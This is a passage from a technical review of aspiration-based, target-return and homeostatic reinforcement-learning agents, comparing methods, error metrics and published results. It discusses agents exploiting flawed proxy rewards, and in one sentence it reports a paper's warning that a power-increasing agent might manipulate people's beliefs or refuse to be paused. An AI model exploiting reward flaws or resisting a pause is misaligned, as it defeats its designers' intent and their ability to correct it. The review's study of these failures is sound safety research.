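Dumas began with a setting called local relative aspiration, written λ. It fixes where the agent aims in each single choice:

aim = lowest Q-value + λ × (highest Q-value − lowest Q-value)

The agent is a maximizer when λ = 1 and a minimizer when λ = 0. If an action's value equals the target, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it picks randomly between the actions with the closest values above and below the target, with probabilities that make the average value equal the target.

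In the five-action example, λ = 0.6 gives an aim of 6, so the agent takes the third action. With λ = 0.7 the aim is 7, and the agent takes the third and fourth actions equally often. With λ = 0.9 it takes the fifth action, which has the hidden flaw, half the time. As Dumas warns, an agent with λ below 1 may still come close enough to maximizing to exploit the reward.

Ordinary Q-learning moves each Q-value towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Dumas replaced the value of the best next action with the aim in the next state. According to the report, another intern proved that the Q-values still converge for every λ.

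The trouble is that λ does not determine the total return. Dumas gives an example with two choices in a row. At the start, the agent can either end the episode with nothing or move on to a second state, where it can get 0 or 20. In the second state it aims for 20λ. At the start it therefore chooses between 0 and 20λ, and aims for λ × 20λ. Its expected return is

20λ²

With λ = 0.5, the agent averages 5, although half the maximum is 10. It would need a λ of about 0.71 to average 10. With ten such choices in a row, λ = 0.5 would give an average of 0.02.

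When actions affect only the reward and not the next state, as in a bandit task, the return rises linearly with λ. In most other tasks, the shape of the curve depends on the task. A designer could measure the curve and use it to choose the right λ, but would have to repeat this for every new task.

A fixed λ can also make an agent more random than necessary. Suppose an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days, and its target is one apple in total. With λ = 0.5, it tosses a coin on both days and ends up with the wrong number half the time. Buying one apple on the first day and none on the second would work every time, but λ would have to change from 1 to 0 between the two days.

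### Passing a target from step to step

Dumas therefore gave the agent a target for the whole episode and updated it after every step. The obvious method is to subtract each reward from the target and, if the agent discounts future rewards, divide the result by γ. Without discounting, a target of 10 becomes 6 after a reward of 4.

Subtraction fails when a random transition puts the agent in a state from which it cannot reach the remaining target. In Dumas's example, the target is 10 and the first action leads to one of two equally likely states. In the first, the agent already has 15 and cannot collect the −5 it now needs, so it finishes with 15. In the second, it has 1, collects the missing 9 and finishes with 10. Its average is therefore 12.5, and to bring that down to 10 it would have to finish with only 5 whenever it reached the second state. An agent that meets its target on average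 may have to miss it deliberately in some episodes to make up for luck in others.

The agent rescales its target at each step to avoid impossible targets. It first calculates the target's relative position between the lowest and highest expected returns that the chosen action allows. In the next state, it sets a new target at the same relative position between the lowest and highest returns available there.

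*[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, a post from SatisfIA, a project on aspiration-based agents that Heitzig leads, illustrates the arithmetic with a shopping trip. An agent wants 2.5 apples on average and takes the bus to a market, where it can buy three or six. The bus arrives in time with probability 2/3, and otherwise the agent goes home with nothing. It would average 2 apples per trip if it always bought three, and 4 if it always bought six. The target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. At the market, the agent therefore aims for a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75, by buying six apples with probability 1/4 and three otherwise. Its average over all trips is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

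With subtraction, the agent's target would still be 2.5 apples when it reached the market. It would buy three, the smallest amount on sale, and average only 2.

Dumas proved that rescaling gives the right average if the agent knows the values involved. A learning agent has to estimate them, and it cannot derive an action's range from ordinary Q-values without knowing which states may follow. Dumas's first rescaling agent, AR-DQN, therefore trained three neural networks at once, one to estimate the value of each action and two to estimate the ends of its range.

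A later version, LRAR-DQN, first trains two agents with different fixed settings of λ and uses the values they learn as the ends of the range. The two agents can learn separately, which should make training more stable. A designer can also change the target afterwards without retraining.

### Measuring the error over many targets

To score an agent, Dumas gave the algorithm n different targets and compared each with the average return that it reached:

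target error = √(sum of (average return − target)² / n)

A perfect aspiration-based agent scores 0. Dumas scaled the returns so that the best policy gets a return of 1, and used ten targets for each version of the algorithm.

An agent could hit a single target by accident, so it should be tested on many. If the targets are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, a maximizer hits the last one exactly, but its root-mean-square error over all ten is 0.53. An agent that always gets 0.55, whatever its target, has an error of 0.29. A trained agent has to do clearly better than that before its score is good evidence that it follows its targets.

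The formula uses averages, so a tester should at least apply it to each training run separately. If one run overshoots a target by 0.2 and another undershoots it by 0.2, averaging the runs first gives an error of 0, although both agents missed the target.

### Results in three tasks

Dumas generally averaged results over ten training runs, each with 100 evaluation episodes. Agents with a fixed λ behaved mostly as the theory predicts.

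| Task | Reward | How return rose with λ |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated bandit | Each arm's average reward plus random noise, over a set number of rounds | In a straight line |
| Boat race | 3 for entering an arrow tile in the right direction, −1 for any other move | Roughly with the square of λ |
| Empty grid | 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit) for reaching the goal, otherwise 0 | Roughly with the square of λ, with noise and a drop at λ = 1 |

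The drop at λ = 1 shows that ordinary maximization was also unreliable in the empty grid. Dumas had no time to tune the DQN for this task, so its poor results there may have little to do with targets.

AR-DQN did worse than plain subtraction. Early in training its value estimates were far off, so it rescaled its targets wrongly and learned poor behaviour. It also explored less as training went on, and it got stuck with that behaviour before the estimates improved. In the bandit task the estimates were too low, so the agent treated a reachable target as unreachable. Correcting for this made it maximize reward in the early steps.

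Dumas then blended the two methods, with a setting ρ that ranges from 0 (pure subtraction) to 1 (pure rescaling). The target error was low only when ρ was small. Another setting, which smoothed changes in λ between steps, had no consistent effect.

LRAR-DQN did better, but it needed long training. After 100,000 steps in the bandit task and the boat race, the two agents that supply the range had settled on their final behaviour, but the networks still underestimated the values. Subtraction already worked as well as it did after a million steps, while rescaling needed the full million to match it.

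In the boat race, rescaling probably could not have done better than tie with subtraction. The race involves no chance, so after a reward of 3, both ends of the range fall by exactly 3 (ignoring discounting). Keeping the target at the same relative position in the range therefore lowers it by 3, just as subtraction does. In the bandit task, chance affects the rewards but not what the agent can earn in later rounds. Neither task includes a situation like the late bus, where rescaling should have an advantage, so these experiments show its drawback in training but not its benefit.

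In the empty grid, LRAR-DQN performed poorly. Dumas suspects that the two supporting agents learned from different parts of the room. The one with the lower λ mostly stayed in the top-left corner, while the other headed for the goal, so each may have had poor estimates where the other had good ones. Dumas did not test this explanation but proposed training both agents further on the states that the finished agent visits. Dumas concludes that the results are promising in bandits but that the method is not yet stable enough to replace ordinary DQN.

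### Why an exact target is harder than a maximum

A maximizer only has to rank the actions correctly. If its network halves every value in the five-action example, the estimates become 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The fifth action still has the highest estimate, so the maximizer behaves as before.

The same error also makes an agent with a target fail. If the target is 3, the agent takes the third action, which it believes to be worth 3, and gets 6. If the target is 6, it estimates that every action will return less, so by Dumas's rule it takes the one with the highest estimate. This is the fifth action, which has a proxy return of 10 and a true return of 0. An aspiration-based agent that underestimates its options can therefore become a maximizer and run into the flaw that its target was meant to help it avoid.

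Overestimates make the agent fall short of its target. If the network doubles every value, an agent with a target of 6 estimates that the second action is worth 8, so it mixes this action with the first and averages only 3.

Subtraction tolerates errors better because it uses the rewards that the agent actually received. If the agent collects too much at first, its remaining target falls, and in the boat race it can remove the surplus with moves that each lower its return by 1. This requires frequent rewards. In the empty grid, the only reward comes at the end, when the agent can no longer correct its return.

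Rescaling also creates a loop in training. The value estimates determine the targets, the targets determine the agent's behaviour, and that behaviour determines the values the networks are trained to estimate. A tester who finds a large target error should therefore compare the agent's predicted returns with its actual ones. If they disagree, the estimates are probably at fault rather than the rule for passing on targets.

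### Planning with a known model

An agent with a correct model of its task can calculate the values instead of learning them. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, including Heitzig, 2024) presents a planner for this case. The planner also handles several measures at once, and the agent doesn't have to maximize any of them. For example, a user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, at no more than one euro each. The agent must then act so that the expected totals of apples, oranges and money spent form an acceptable combination.

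For a single measure, the planner starts by calculating the lowest and highest expected total for every state and action, working backwards from the end of the episode. It then repeats four steps:

1. It gives each action its own target, which is the current target or, if the action cannot reach that, the closest value it can reach.
2. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current one, and one whose target is at or above it.
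3. It chooses between these two at random, with probabilities that make the average equal to the current target.
4. It takes the chosen action, observes the next state and rescales the target.

With several measures, the range between lowest and highest becomes a shape whose corners are the vectors of expected totals of different reference policies. For two measures, the planner needs three reference policies, whose vectors form a triangle. The triangle changes from state to state, and the planner keeps the target at the same relative position within it. If the user gave a set of acceptable values instead of a single point, the planner shifts the set and, if necessary, shrinks it to fit.

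Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals fall in the acceptable set if the model is correct, the set contains something achievable and the task never returns to an earlier state. They also prove that the computation at each step grows linearly with the number of actions and at most polynomially with the number of measures. The planner's target error is therefore provably zero under these conditions, and running it with a correct model could only reveal a bug in the program.

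They could not prove how long the planner takes to find suitable reference policies, so they measured it. They generated random tasks with ten steps, two actions at each step and two possible outcomes for each action, which gives about a million possible endings. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of measures d from 1 to 8. The planner tried fewer than 2d + 1 policies on average, or fewer than 17 with eight measures. They also recorded one sample episode with two measures on a five-by-five grid, and the final target stayed inside the set the user had asked for.

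These computations concern speed and feasibility. They don't show how the planner behaves when its model is wrong, the condition that caused most of the trouble in Dumas's experiments. Dima and colleagues consider their preliminary results with learned values for a single measure encouraging, but give no figures.

### Choosing among policies that meet the target

Usually, many policies meet the same target, and the planner leaves a choice among them. On the shopping trip, the agent could also walk to the market and buy three apples with probability 5/6, and otherwise stay at home. This averages 2.5 apples, the same as taking the bus, but the standard deviation is about 1.1 apples instead of 2.1 because the agent never comes home with six.

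Besides low variation, Dima and colleagues suggest two safety criteria for choosing between candidate actions. One is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the future could become if the agent malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. It is calculated by taking the most random future the agent could bring about from a given state and finding its Shannon entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. If five actions lead to five different final states, the potential is log 5, or about 1.6. If the agent can do only one thing and its outcome is certain, the potential is 0. An agent that prefers low values avoids positions from which it could cause a lot of disorder.

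The other safety criterion is distance from a default policy, which might come from watching people do similar tasks. An action counts against the agent if people rarely take it.

Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any of these measures, because the agent would then be optimizing again, with a new and possibly flawed objective. Instead, they have the agent draw candidate actions at random, with lower probabilities for actions that score badly. They also argue that random choice itself helps, because a randomly chosen action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

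A criterion that looks only one step ahead can have the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose an agent has to collect ten apples in five days, can pick at most four a day, and tries to avoid extreme actions by picking as few as possible each day. It picks none on the first two days and two on the third, and then has to pick the maximum of four on each of the last two. Dima and colleagues therefore describe versions of their criteria that account for later steps but require more computation. They did not test whether any of the criteria makes an agent safer.

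### Zero target error and the exploit

In the five-action example, these choices matter a lot, but little of their effect shows up in the target error. The table compares agents that all aim for 6 in two cases. In the original case, the fifth action is secretly worth 0. In the second, the fifth action is worth what it appears to be, and the third is secretly worth 0.

| How the agent chooses | Target error | True return, flaw in fifth action | True return, flaw in third action |
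|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between first and fifth | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Closest action to the target (Dumas) | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Two candidates drawn with equal chances | 0 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Two candidates drawn as often as people take them | 0 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Maximizer, for comparison | 4 | 0 | 10 |

The two rows with candidates follow the four steps of the single-measure planner. At a weight of 1, the default-policy criterion draws candidates as often as people take them, and the people here again take the flawed action only 2% of the time.

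Dumas's rule does well when the flaw is in an extreme action but fails completely when it is at the target, while the coin toss fails completely in the first case and does well in the second. Only the agent guided by human behaviour does well in both, and like a quantilizer, it relies on people rarely taking the flawed action. Disordering potential would not help here, because every action ends the episode and the agent has no later chance to cause disorder.

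The planner can also take the flaw into account directly. Dima and colleagues point out that a measure can record whether an event happens, so a user could ask for an average of 6 and at most a 5% chance of the fifth action. This works only if the user already knows about the flaw.

In the boat race, too, an agent can reach its target without completing a lap. Dumas compared returns with targets but did not measure progress around the track, so a low error does not show that the agent was racing.

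### Later work from the project

SatisfIA lists simulations in AI safety gridworlds among its methods, which would allow a comparison of target error with hidden performance. Heitzig's more recent paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), instead describes an agent that tries to increase people's power to reach a wide range of goals. The agent favours actions that give people more power but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one. The paper includes a learning experiment in a gridworld and warns that such an agent might sometimes manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to let them pause it.

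*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) continues this approach with a robot that receives no external reward and steers towards states in which people have more long-term power. Neither design has a target return, so neither can be evaluated by target error. Dumas's 2023 experiments remain this group's most detailed results on whether a trained agent can reach an exact return.

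## Sequence models prompted with a target return

Dumas's agents learned to reach an exact return by trial and error. A model can also learn from recorded episodes which actions tend to precede which returns, and a user can then request a return when running the model. Dima and colleagues count the best-known model of this kind, the Decision Transformer, among the designs that do not maximize, because it is meant to achieve an expected return equal to a set value. Its designers mostly used it to get high returns, so researchers have tested it and its successors both by the return achieved, as they would any maximizer, and by how closely that return matches the requested one.

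### How the Decision Transformer works

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to predict actions. The method has five steps:

1. For every step of a recorded episode, add up the rewards from there to the end. This sum is the return-to-go.
2. Show the model the most recent steps (30 in most of the Atari games), each as a return-to-go, a state and an action, and train it to predict the recorded action.
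3. At test time, enter the target return as the first return-to-go.
4. Carry out the action that the model predicts, and subtract the reward from the target.
5. Repeat until the episode ends.

Step 4 updates the target by plain subtraction, which Dumas also tried. The model has no estimate of the highest and lowest returns still available, so it cannot check whether the remaining target is achievable.

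The usual test data come from D4RL, a collection of recordings of simulated robots such as Hopper, Walker2d and the two-legged runner HalfCheetah. The "medium" recordings come from a policy about a third as good as an expert. "Medium-replay" contains what an agent experienced while training up to that level, and "medium-expert" adds an equal amount of expert data to the medium recordings. Scores are scaled so that 100 matches an expert's performance.

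In the standard test, researchers give the model a very high target and report the return it achieves. Chen and colleagues got an average score of 74.7 over the nine combinations of these robots and datasets, compared with 63.9 for CQL, a strong maximizer that learns from the same recordings. Because researchers use the target only to request as much reward as possible, this test doesn't show what the model does with a lower one.

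### Requested and achieved returns

Chen and colleagues also varied the target and measured the average return. The target and the average return were highly correlated in every task and matched almost perfectly in Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. In the Atari game Seaquest, the model achieved higher returns than any in its data when the target was also higher than any of them.

Later tests were less favourable. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) trained the model on medium-replay recordings of a four-legged robot called Ant and tracked the return-to-go during each episode. The return-to-go should end at zero, but for every target it fell in a nearly straight line to far below zero, which means the robot kept collecting reward at the same rate after reaching its target.

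The researchers suspected the model's attention mechanism, which divides a fixed total weight among the inputs. Nearly all the weight went to the states and very little to the returns-to-go. Their own model, RADT, processes the returns-to-go separately and feeds them into every layer, so the network cannot easily ignore them.

Both models were tested on seven evenly spaced targets, from the bottom 5% to the top 5% of returns in the data. The table gives the average absolute error on a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100.

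| Task and data | Decision Transformer | RADT |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium-replay | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Hopper, medium | 16.3 | 6.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| Average of all 12 robot tasks | 19.5 | 10.8 |
| Pong | 20.4 | 10.4 |
| Qbert | 184.1 | 40.7 |

An agent that always returned 50 would have an error of 28.6. The Decision Transformer does only slightly better than that on average over the robot tasks, and neither model does better on the medium HalfCheetah data. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which most of the recorded returns lie close together. In several tasks, the older models produced the same return whatever the target. StARformer, another transformer in the comparison, came close to targets of 50 and 66.7 on the medium Ant data, but its error over all seven targets was 32.8.

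RADT reduced the error by 44.6% in the robot tasks and 65.5% in four Atari games, according to the results section. The introduction gives 54.9% and 34.4%, which seem to be the shares of the error that remained. The Atari figure depends heavily on Qbert, where the Decision Transformer far overshot its targets and its results varied widely between training runs.

Tanaka and colleagues aim for a small expected error in each episode, whereas Dumas compares the target with an average return. The two measures can differ for agents that gamble. The coin-tossing agent from the five-action example has a target error of 0 by Dumas's measure, but it misses its target of 6 by an average of 4.8 per episode.

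### Higher scores can come with worse tracking

Other researchers improved the Decision Transformer's scores by adding a network that estimates Q-values and training the model to prefer actions with high estimates. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested how well such models follow a target. They tried targets ranging from the lowest to the highest D4RL score, ran 30 episodes for each, and calculated the root-mean-square error, as Dumas did. The averages over the nine robot tasks are as follows.

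| Model | Score at a very high target | Error over all targets |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| Decision ConvFormer | 82.2 | 17.9 |
| QT (uses Q-values) | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS (uses Q-values) | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT (Yang and Zhang) | 95.2 | 9.0 |

QT and QCS beat the Decision Transformer on return but followed targets much less accurately. Their errors were larger than the error of about 29 that an agent would get by ignoring its target and always scoring 50, the middle of the range. On the medium-expert Walker2d data, QT's error was 63.7, which is worse than the error of about 58 from always scoring 100. Yang and Zhang explain that training on Q-values pushes such models towards the best available action regardless of the target.

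Q-ALIGN DT uses Q-values differently. Training shifts the target up or down at random and penalizes the model only when the higher target leads to an action with a lower Q-value. This teaches the model which way to respond to a change in target, while the recordings still teach it how much return goes with each target. Q-ALIGN DT had both the best scores and the lowest average error, so a model does not have to sacrifice one for the other.

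Yang and Zhang report that many of the older models barely respond to the target in HalfCheetah. That seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found a nearly perfect match between target and achieved returns there with medium-replay data. Much of the disagreement may come from the range of targets. A model that scores at most 37 will miss a target of 90 even if it follows lower targets well.

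The next table separates the two problems. It assumes that targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that a model's score at a very high target is the best it can do. The last two columns give the error for a model that matches every target up to that score and for one that gets that score whatever the target.

| HalfCheetah model and data | Best score | Measured error | Error if it follows reachable targets | Error if it ignores targets |
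|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, medium-replay | 36.6 | 30.9 | 29.1 | 31.8 |
| Decision Transformer, medium | 42.6 | 29.2 | 25.1 | 29.8 |
| Decision Transformer, medium-expert | 86.8 | 19.8 | 2.8 | 46.8 |
| Q-ALIGN DT, medium-replay | 57.1 | 17.8 | 16.2 | 29.7 |
| Q-ALIGN DT, medium | 65.3 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 32.7 |
| Q-ALIGN DT, medium-expert | 98.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 56.7 |

Q-ALIGN DT's error is close to the best possible in all three cases. The Decision Transformer's return hardly depended on its target on the medium data and followed it only roughly on medium-expert. On medium-replay, the last two columns are too close for the error to show whether Chen and colleagues were right. A plot of achieved against requested return could show this, as could an error calculated only over targets the model can reach.

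### Targets that are rare in the data

In *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this limit by deleting the best episodes from the Hopper and Walker2d recordings. The Decision Transformer often missed targets in the range with little data. Their model, Doctor, came closest to the requested return, including near the highest return left in the data.

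Doctor generates candidate actions for a range of targets around the requested one. The same network also estimates the return that would follow each candidate, and the model takes the action whose estimate is closest to the requested target. On medium data, this check reduced the average error from 26.2 to 16.2 in HalfCheetah and from 28.6 to 12.0 in Walker2d. Pei and colleagues prove that the chosen action's value misses the target by at most the gap between the target and the closest candidate's true value, plus twice the largest error in the estimates.

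Low targets can still be difficult to match. Pei and colleagues show one episode for each of three targets in a maze where the agent earns more the closer it stays to a goal. The agent earned 80.2 with a target of 80, 46.9 with a target of 40, and 37.8 with a target of 10, nearly four times the requested return.

If the target is higher than every estimate, Doctor takes the candidate with the highest estimate. Yang and Zhang prove that their model also approaches a maximizer as the target grows. This helps both models in the standard test, but it also means that a target meant to prevent maximization fails to do so if it is set too high by mistake, as with Dumas's agents.

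### When the model mistakes luck for skill

Even unlimited data would not make these models reliable in tasks that involve chance. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates this with a choice among three actions. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. The third is a worse gamble that never pays exactly 1.

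Suppose the recordings contain 100 episodes of each action. Of the 150 episodes that ended with a return of 1, 100 took the safe action and 50 won the first gamble. With a target of 1, the model copies these episodes in proportion, so it gambles a third of the time. Its average return is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

The model could have met its target every time by taking the safe action. It gambles because the 50 lost gambles ended with a different return, so they are not among the episodes it copies. More recorded episodes would not change the proportions.

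Low targets have the same problem. The lost gambles must average −6 for the overall average to be −2.5. If every lost gamble returns exactly −6 and no other action does, a model prompted with a target of −6 will gamble every time and average −2.5, well above its target.

Paster and colleagues prove that imitation reaches a target reliably only if knowing the final return gives no extra information about the chance events along the way. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reflects the same condition by assuming that chance plays almost no part in what happens after each action. Under that assumption, it shows that the gap between target and actual return consists mainly of a small bias and an error that shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes.

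Paster and colleagues fix the problem with a method called ESPER. It groups episodes by the agent's behaviour, so that the grouping contains no information about luck, and then labels each episode with its group's average return. In the example, all episodes of the first gamble get the label −2.5, so only the safe action still has the label 1.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on the three-action task and on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random and the agent gets a reward of 1 for building a 128 tile. In the three-action task, ESPER's best average return was 1.0 and the Decision Transformer's was −0.02. In 2048, ESPER reached 0.81 and the Decision Transformer 0.57. By changing the target, they could make ESPER win from 30% to 80% of its games of 2048. Increasing the training data from 5% to 100% of five million steps did not help the Decision Transformer.

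Most benchmarks don't reveal this weakness because their robot simulations and Atari games involve little or no chance. A low target error on D4RL is therefore weak evidence that a model would hit its target in a task like Dumas's noisy bandit or the trip with the late bus.

### Restraint or poor play

A model can match a low target without learning to stop. It imitates episodes that ended at that return, and an episode can end there because the agent held back or because it failed. Medium-replay recordings include an agent's early training, so many of their low returns come from a robot that had not yet learned to walk. Chen and colleagues describe the target as setting the model's level of expertise, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Tanaka and colleagues suggest using it to create weaker video game opponents for beginners.

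There is some evidence of more sensible behaviour at low targets. In HalfCheetah, the reward is forward speed minus a cost for effort. Yang and Zhang found that their model ran faster with higher targets and moved more cautiously with lower ones. They then tested it, without further training, on a task that requires running at a set speed, and controlled it only through the target return. Scores closer to zero are better on this task. Their model scored −142 and the Decision Transformer scored −765. A method trained on the task and given short expert demonstrations scored −39.

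Running slowly throughout an episode is different from stopping once the target is met. The return-to-go plots from Tanaka and colleagues test stopping more directly, because the curve of an agent that stops at its target should level off at zero. RADT's curves leveled off near zero, while the Decision Transformer's kept falling. The plots do not show whether the robot stood still or fell over. Recording its posture or speed after it met the target would distinguish the two.

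A model that reaches its target early may also have little to imitate, because few recorded robots run well for half an episode and then deliberately collect nothing. Doctor's selection rule has a related problem. It limits the return by choosing worse options rather than by stopping, because its value estimates tend to reflect good play after the current action. Suppose one action allows up to 10 more points and another allows up to 6. With a remaining target of 6, the rule selects the second action, although the agent could also take the first and stop at 6.

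Imitation provides some protection against unusual behaviour. If the environment is deterministic and a fraction q of the recorded episodes ended at the target, a perfect imitator of those episodes makes no course of action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the data. A quantilizer has the same cap. The cap loosens as the target becomes rarer in the data, and there is none for targets beyond the data.

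The cap does not make the intended behaviour more likely than other behaviour that earns the same return. If the boat went back and forth over one tile in 90 of the 100 recorded races that ended with 30 points, a model with a target of 30 will do the same nine times out of ten. Its target error will be zero, but it will rarely make progress around the track. Among these studies, Pei and colleagues came closest to checking for this problem. In a simulation of medical treatment, they counted adverse events separately from return and found that changing the target made the model's treatment more cautious or more aggressive.

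## Agents with bounded needs

Dumas's agents and the sequence models aimed for a target amount of an ordinary reward, where more is always better. A designer can also build the limit into the reward itself. An animal's need for food is limited in this way, since both too little and too much are harmful. Researchers call such objectives homeostatic, after homeostasis, the process by which living things keep their temperature, blood sugar and other variables within narrow bounds.

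### A set point instead of a ceiling

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define homeostatic reward in two steps. Each need has a current level h and an ideal level h\*, called the set point. The drive measures how far all the needs together are from their set points:

drive = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

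The constants n and m determine how strongly large deviations count. The reward for a step is the reduction in drive:

reward = drive before the step − drive after it

With a single need and n = m, the drive is the distance from the set point. Suppose the set point for food is 5 and the agent's level is 2. A meal of 3 units reduces the drive from 3 to 0, so the reward is 3. A second meal of the same size raises the level to 8 and the drive back to 3, so the reward is −3. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) note in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that eating at or above the set point increases the drive, so its reward is negative. The table compares this reward with two others.

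| Reward | First meal (2 to 5) | Second meal (5 to 8) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every unit eaten | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| The same, but nothing for food above 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Homeostatic | 3 | −3 | 0 |

The second reward stops growing, like the capped benchmark scores. An agent that stops after one meal gets the same reward as one that keeps eating, so only the homeostatic reward gives the agent a reason to stop.

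An agent trained on a homeostatic reward is still a maximizer, but its reward peaks at the set point. It may go to extremes to stay there. An agent rewarded for keeping exactly 100 paperclips in a bin could build a fortress around the bin to make sure none go missing.

A homeostatic score could be the average distance from the set point, like the per-episode error that Tanaka and colleagues used. In the five-action example with a set point of 6, the coin-tossing agent's average distance would be 4.8, worse than even the maximizer's 4.

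Total reward can be a misleading score. Without discounting, an episode's total reward equals the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, whatever happened in between. An agent that starves for the whole episode and eats at the last moment gets the same return as one that eats immediately and stays full. Keramati and Gutkin prove that discounting removes this problem for the learner, because maximizing discounted rewards becomes equivalent to minimizing discounted deviations from the set point. Benchmarks usually report undiscounted returns, so a tester should record the deviation at every step.

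### Agents that learned to reach a set point

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, built a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different spot. The agent had one need per resource, and each need's level fell by 0.004 per step. Staying at one spot filled one need while the other three ran down. The agents learned during a single run of 30,000 steps, and their score was the total distance of the four needs from their set points at each step, averaged over the second half of the run.

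The researchers first trained an ordinary DQN with several different set points. Over the last 1,000 steps, the average level was close to each set point, usually slightly below it. A standard maximizing algorithm can therefore learn to stop at a chosen level if going past it reduces its reward. This task may be easier than Dumas's because the agent observes its needs directly and can correct an error at any time.

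The DQN overshot its set points early in training and took a while to settle. A second agent, with a separate network for each need, settled sooner. Halfway through some runs, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one need at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. The DQN lost control of the other three needs and did not clearly recover, while the second agent kept them steady. So an agent that holds its set points in familiar conditions may fail to hold them in new ones.

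### Gridworlds that penalize overeating

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents benchmarks that extend the AI Safety Gridworlds with homeostatic needs. The benchmarks include eight main environments and a simpler one, Food Unbounded, which rewards eating without limit and tests whether an agent can learn to find food at all.

In Food Homeostasis, the agent still earns points for eating, but it loses points whenever its food level, which it can observe, is outside a set range. Food-Drink Homeostasis adds thirst, and extra food does not make up for missing water. Another version adds gold, and a fourth adds both gold and silver, which the agent can collect without limit. The other environments involve dangerous tiles, predators, food that regrows only if the agent does not eat it too quickly, and a food tile that two agents must share.

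On an ordinary return benchmark, an agent that stops eating when it is full scores lower than one that never stops. With these penalties for excess, the agent that stops can score higher, but only if the penalties are weighted so that eating extra food loses more points than it earns.

Pihlakas tested three standard learning algorithms, each with three network designs, and compared them with a random agent and a set of handwritten rules. He also ran the language model GPT-4o-mini once per task. Each learning agent trained for about a million steps and then played 100 test episodes of 400 steps on maps it had not seen. He repeated this 100 times. The table gives the average score of each algorithm's best network design.

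| Task | Random | DQN | PPO | A2C | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food Unbounded | 0.85 | 19.88 | 9.46 | 0.62 | 19.90 |
| Food Homeostasis | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.28 | −92.29 | 8.20 |
| Food-Drink Homeostasis | −181.76 | −182.10 | −184.48 | −184.54 | 16.12 |
| Food-Drink Homeostasis, Gold-Silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −182.58 | −183.18 | 16.82 |
| Food Sustainability | 9.04 | 1.91 | 4.67 | 1.66 | 0.64 |

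DQN matched the handwritten rules on Food Unbounded, so it could find food, but it did no better than chance on Food Homeostasis. Its best score there rose only to −72.91 when training and testing used the same map.

Pihlakas designed the task so that simple maximizers would fail by eating too much. But the published tables add up the points for eating and both penalties, so they do not show directly whether an agent overate or starved.

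Most of the learning agents probably starved. On fixed maps, two versions of A2C averaged exactly −92.75 with one need, and all three averaged exactly twice that, −185.50, with two. An agent that never ate or drank would double its loss in this way. An agent that overate would probably have gone thirsty, because it cannot stand on food and water at once, and the two penalties would be unlikely to match so exactly. So −92.75 is probably the score for never eating, and most of the learning agents came within about two points of it. The random agent also came close, and on Food Unbounded it earned only about 4% as much as the rules, so it was rarely eating.

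If that is right, the results provide little evidence about greed. If the agents also trained on the full score, a perfect maximizer would have done at least as well as the rules. The learning agents failed to find a good policy, which is a different problem from seeking more than they need. Publishing the deficiency and excess penalties separately would settle the question.

In Food Sustainability, the random agent scored higher than every learning agent and the handwritten rules. It took longer to find its first food, which gave the food time to spread across the map. A tester who saw only the scores might mistake this incompetence for careful use of a renewable resource.

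Averages can also hide rare failures. Pihlakas reports cases where DQN did notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%.

### A satisfaction reward with a provable limit

One argument for homeostatic objectives is that they limit how much an agent can gain from extreme actions, which reduces its incentive to take them. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether this limit protects a reward from exploitation. Agents in the study had a task, an extra reward for satisfying their needs, and an easy way to reset those needs without doing the task.

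He used two small gridworlds from MiniGrid, a collection of tasks with keys, doors and rooms. In DoorKey-8x8, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridorS3R1, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent receives a reward of 1 − 0.9t/T if it succeeds at step t, where T is the step limit, and 0 if it fails. It sees only a 7×7 area in front of it and has seven actions, one of which, "done", normally has no effect.

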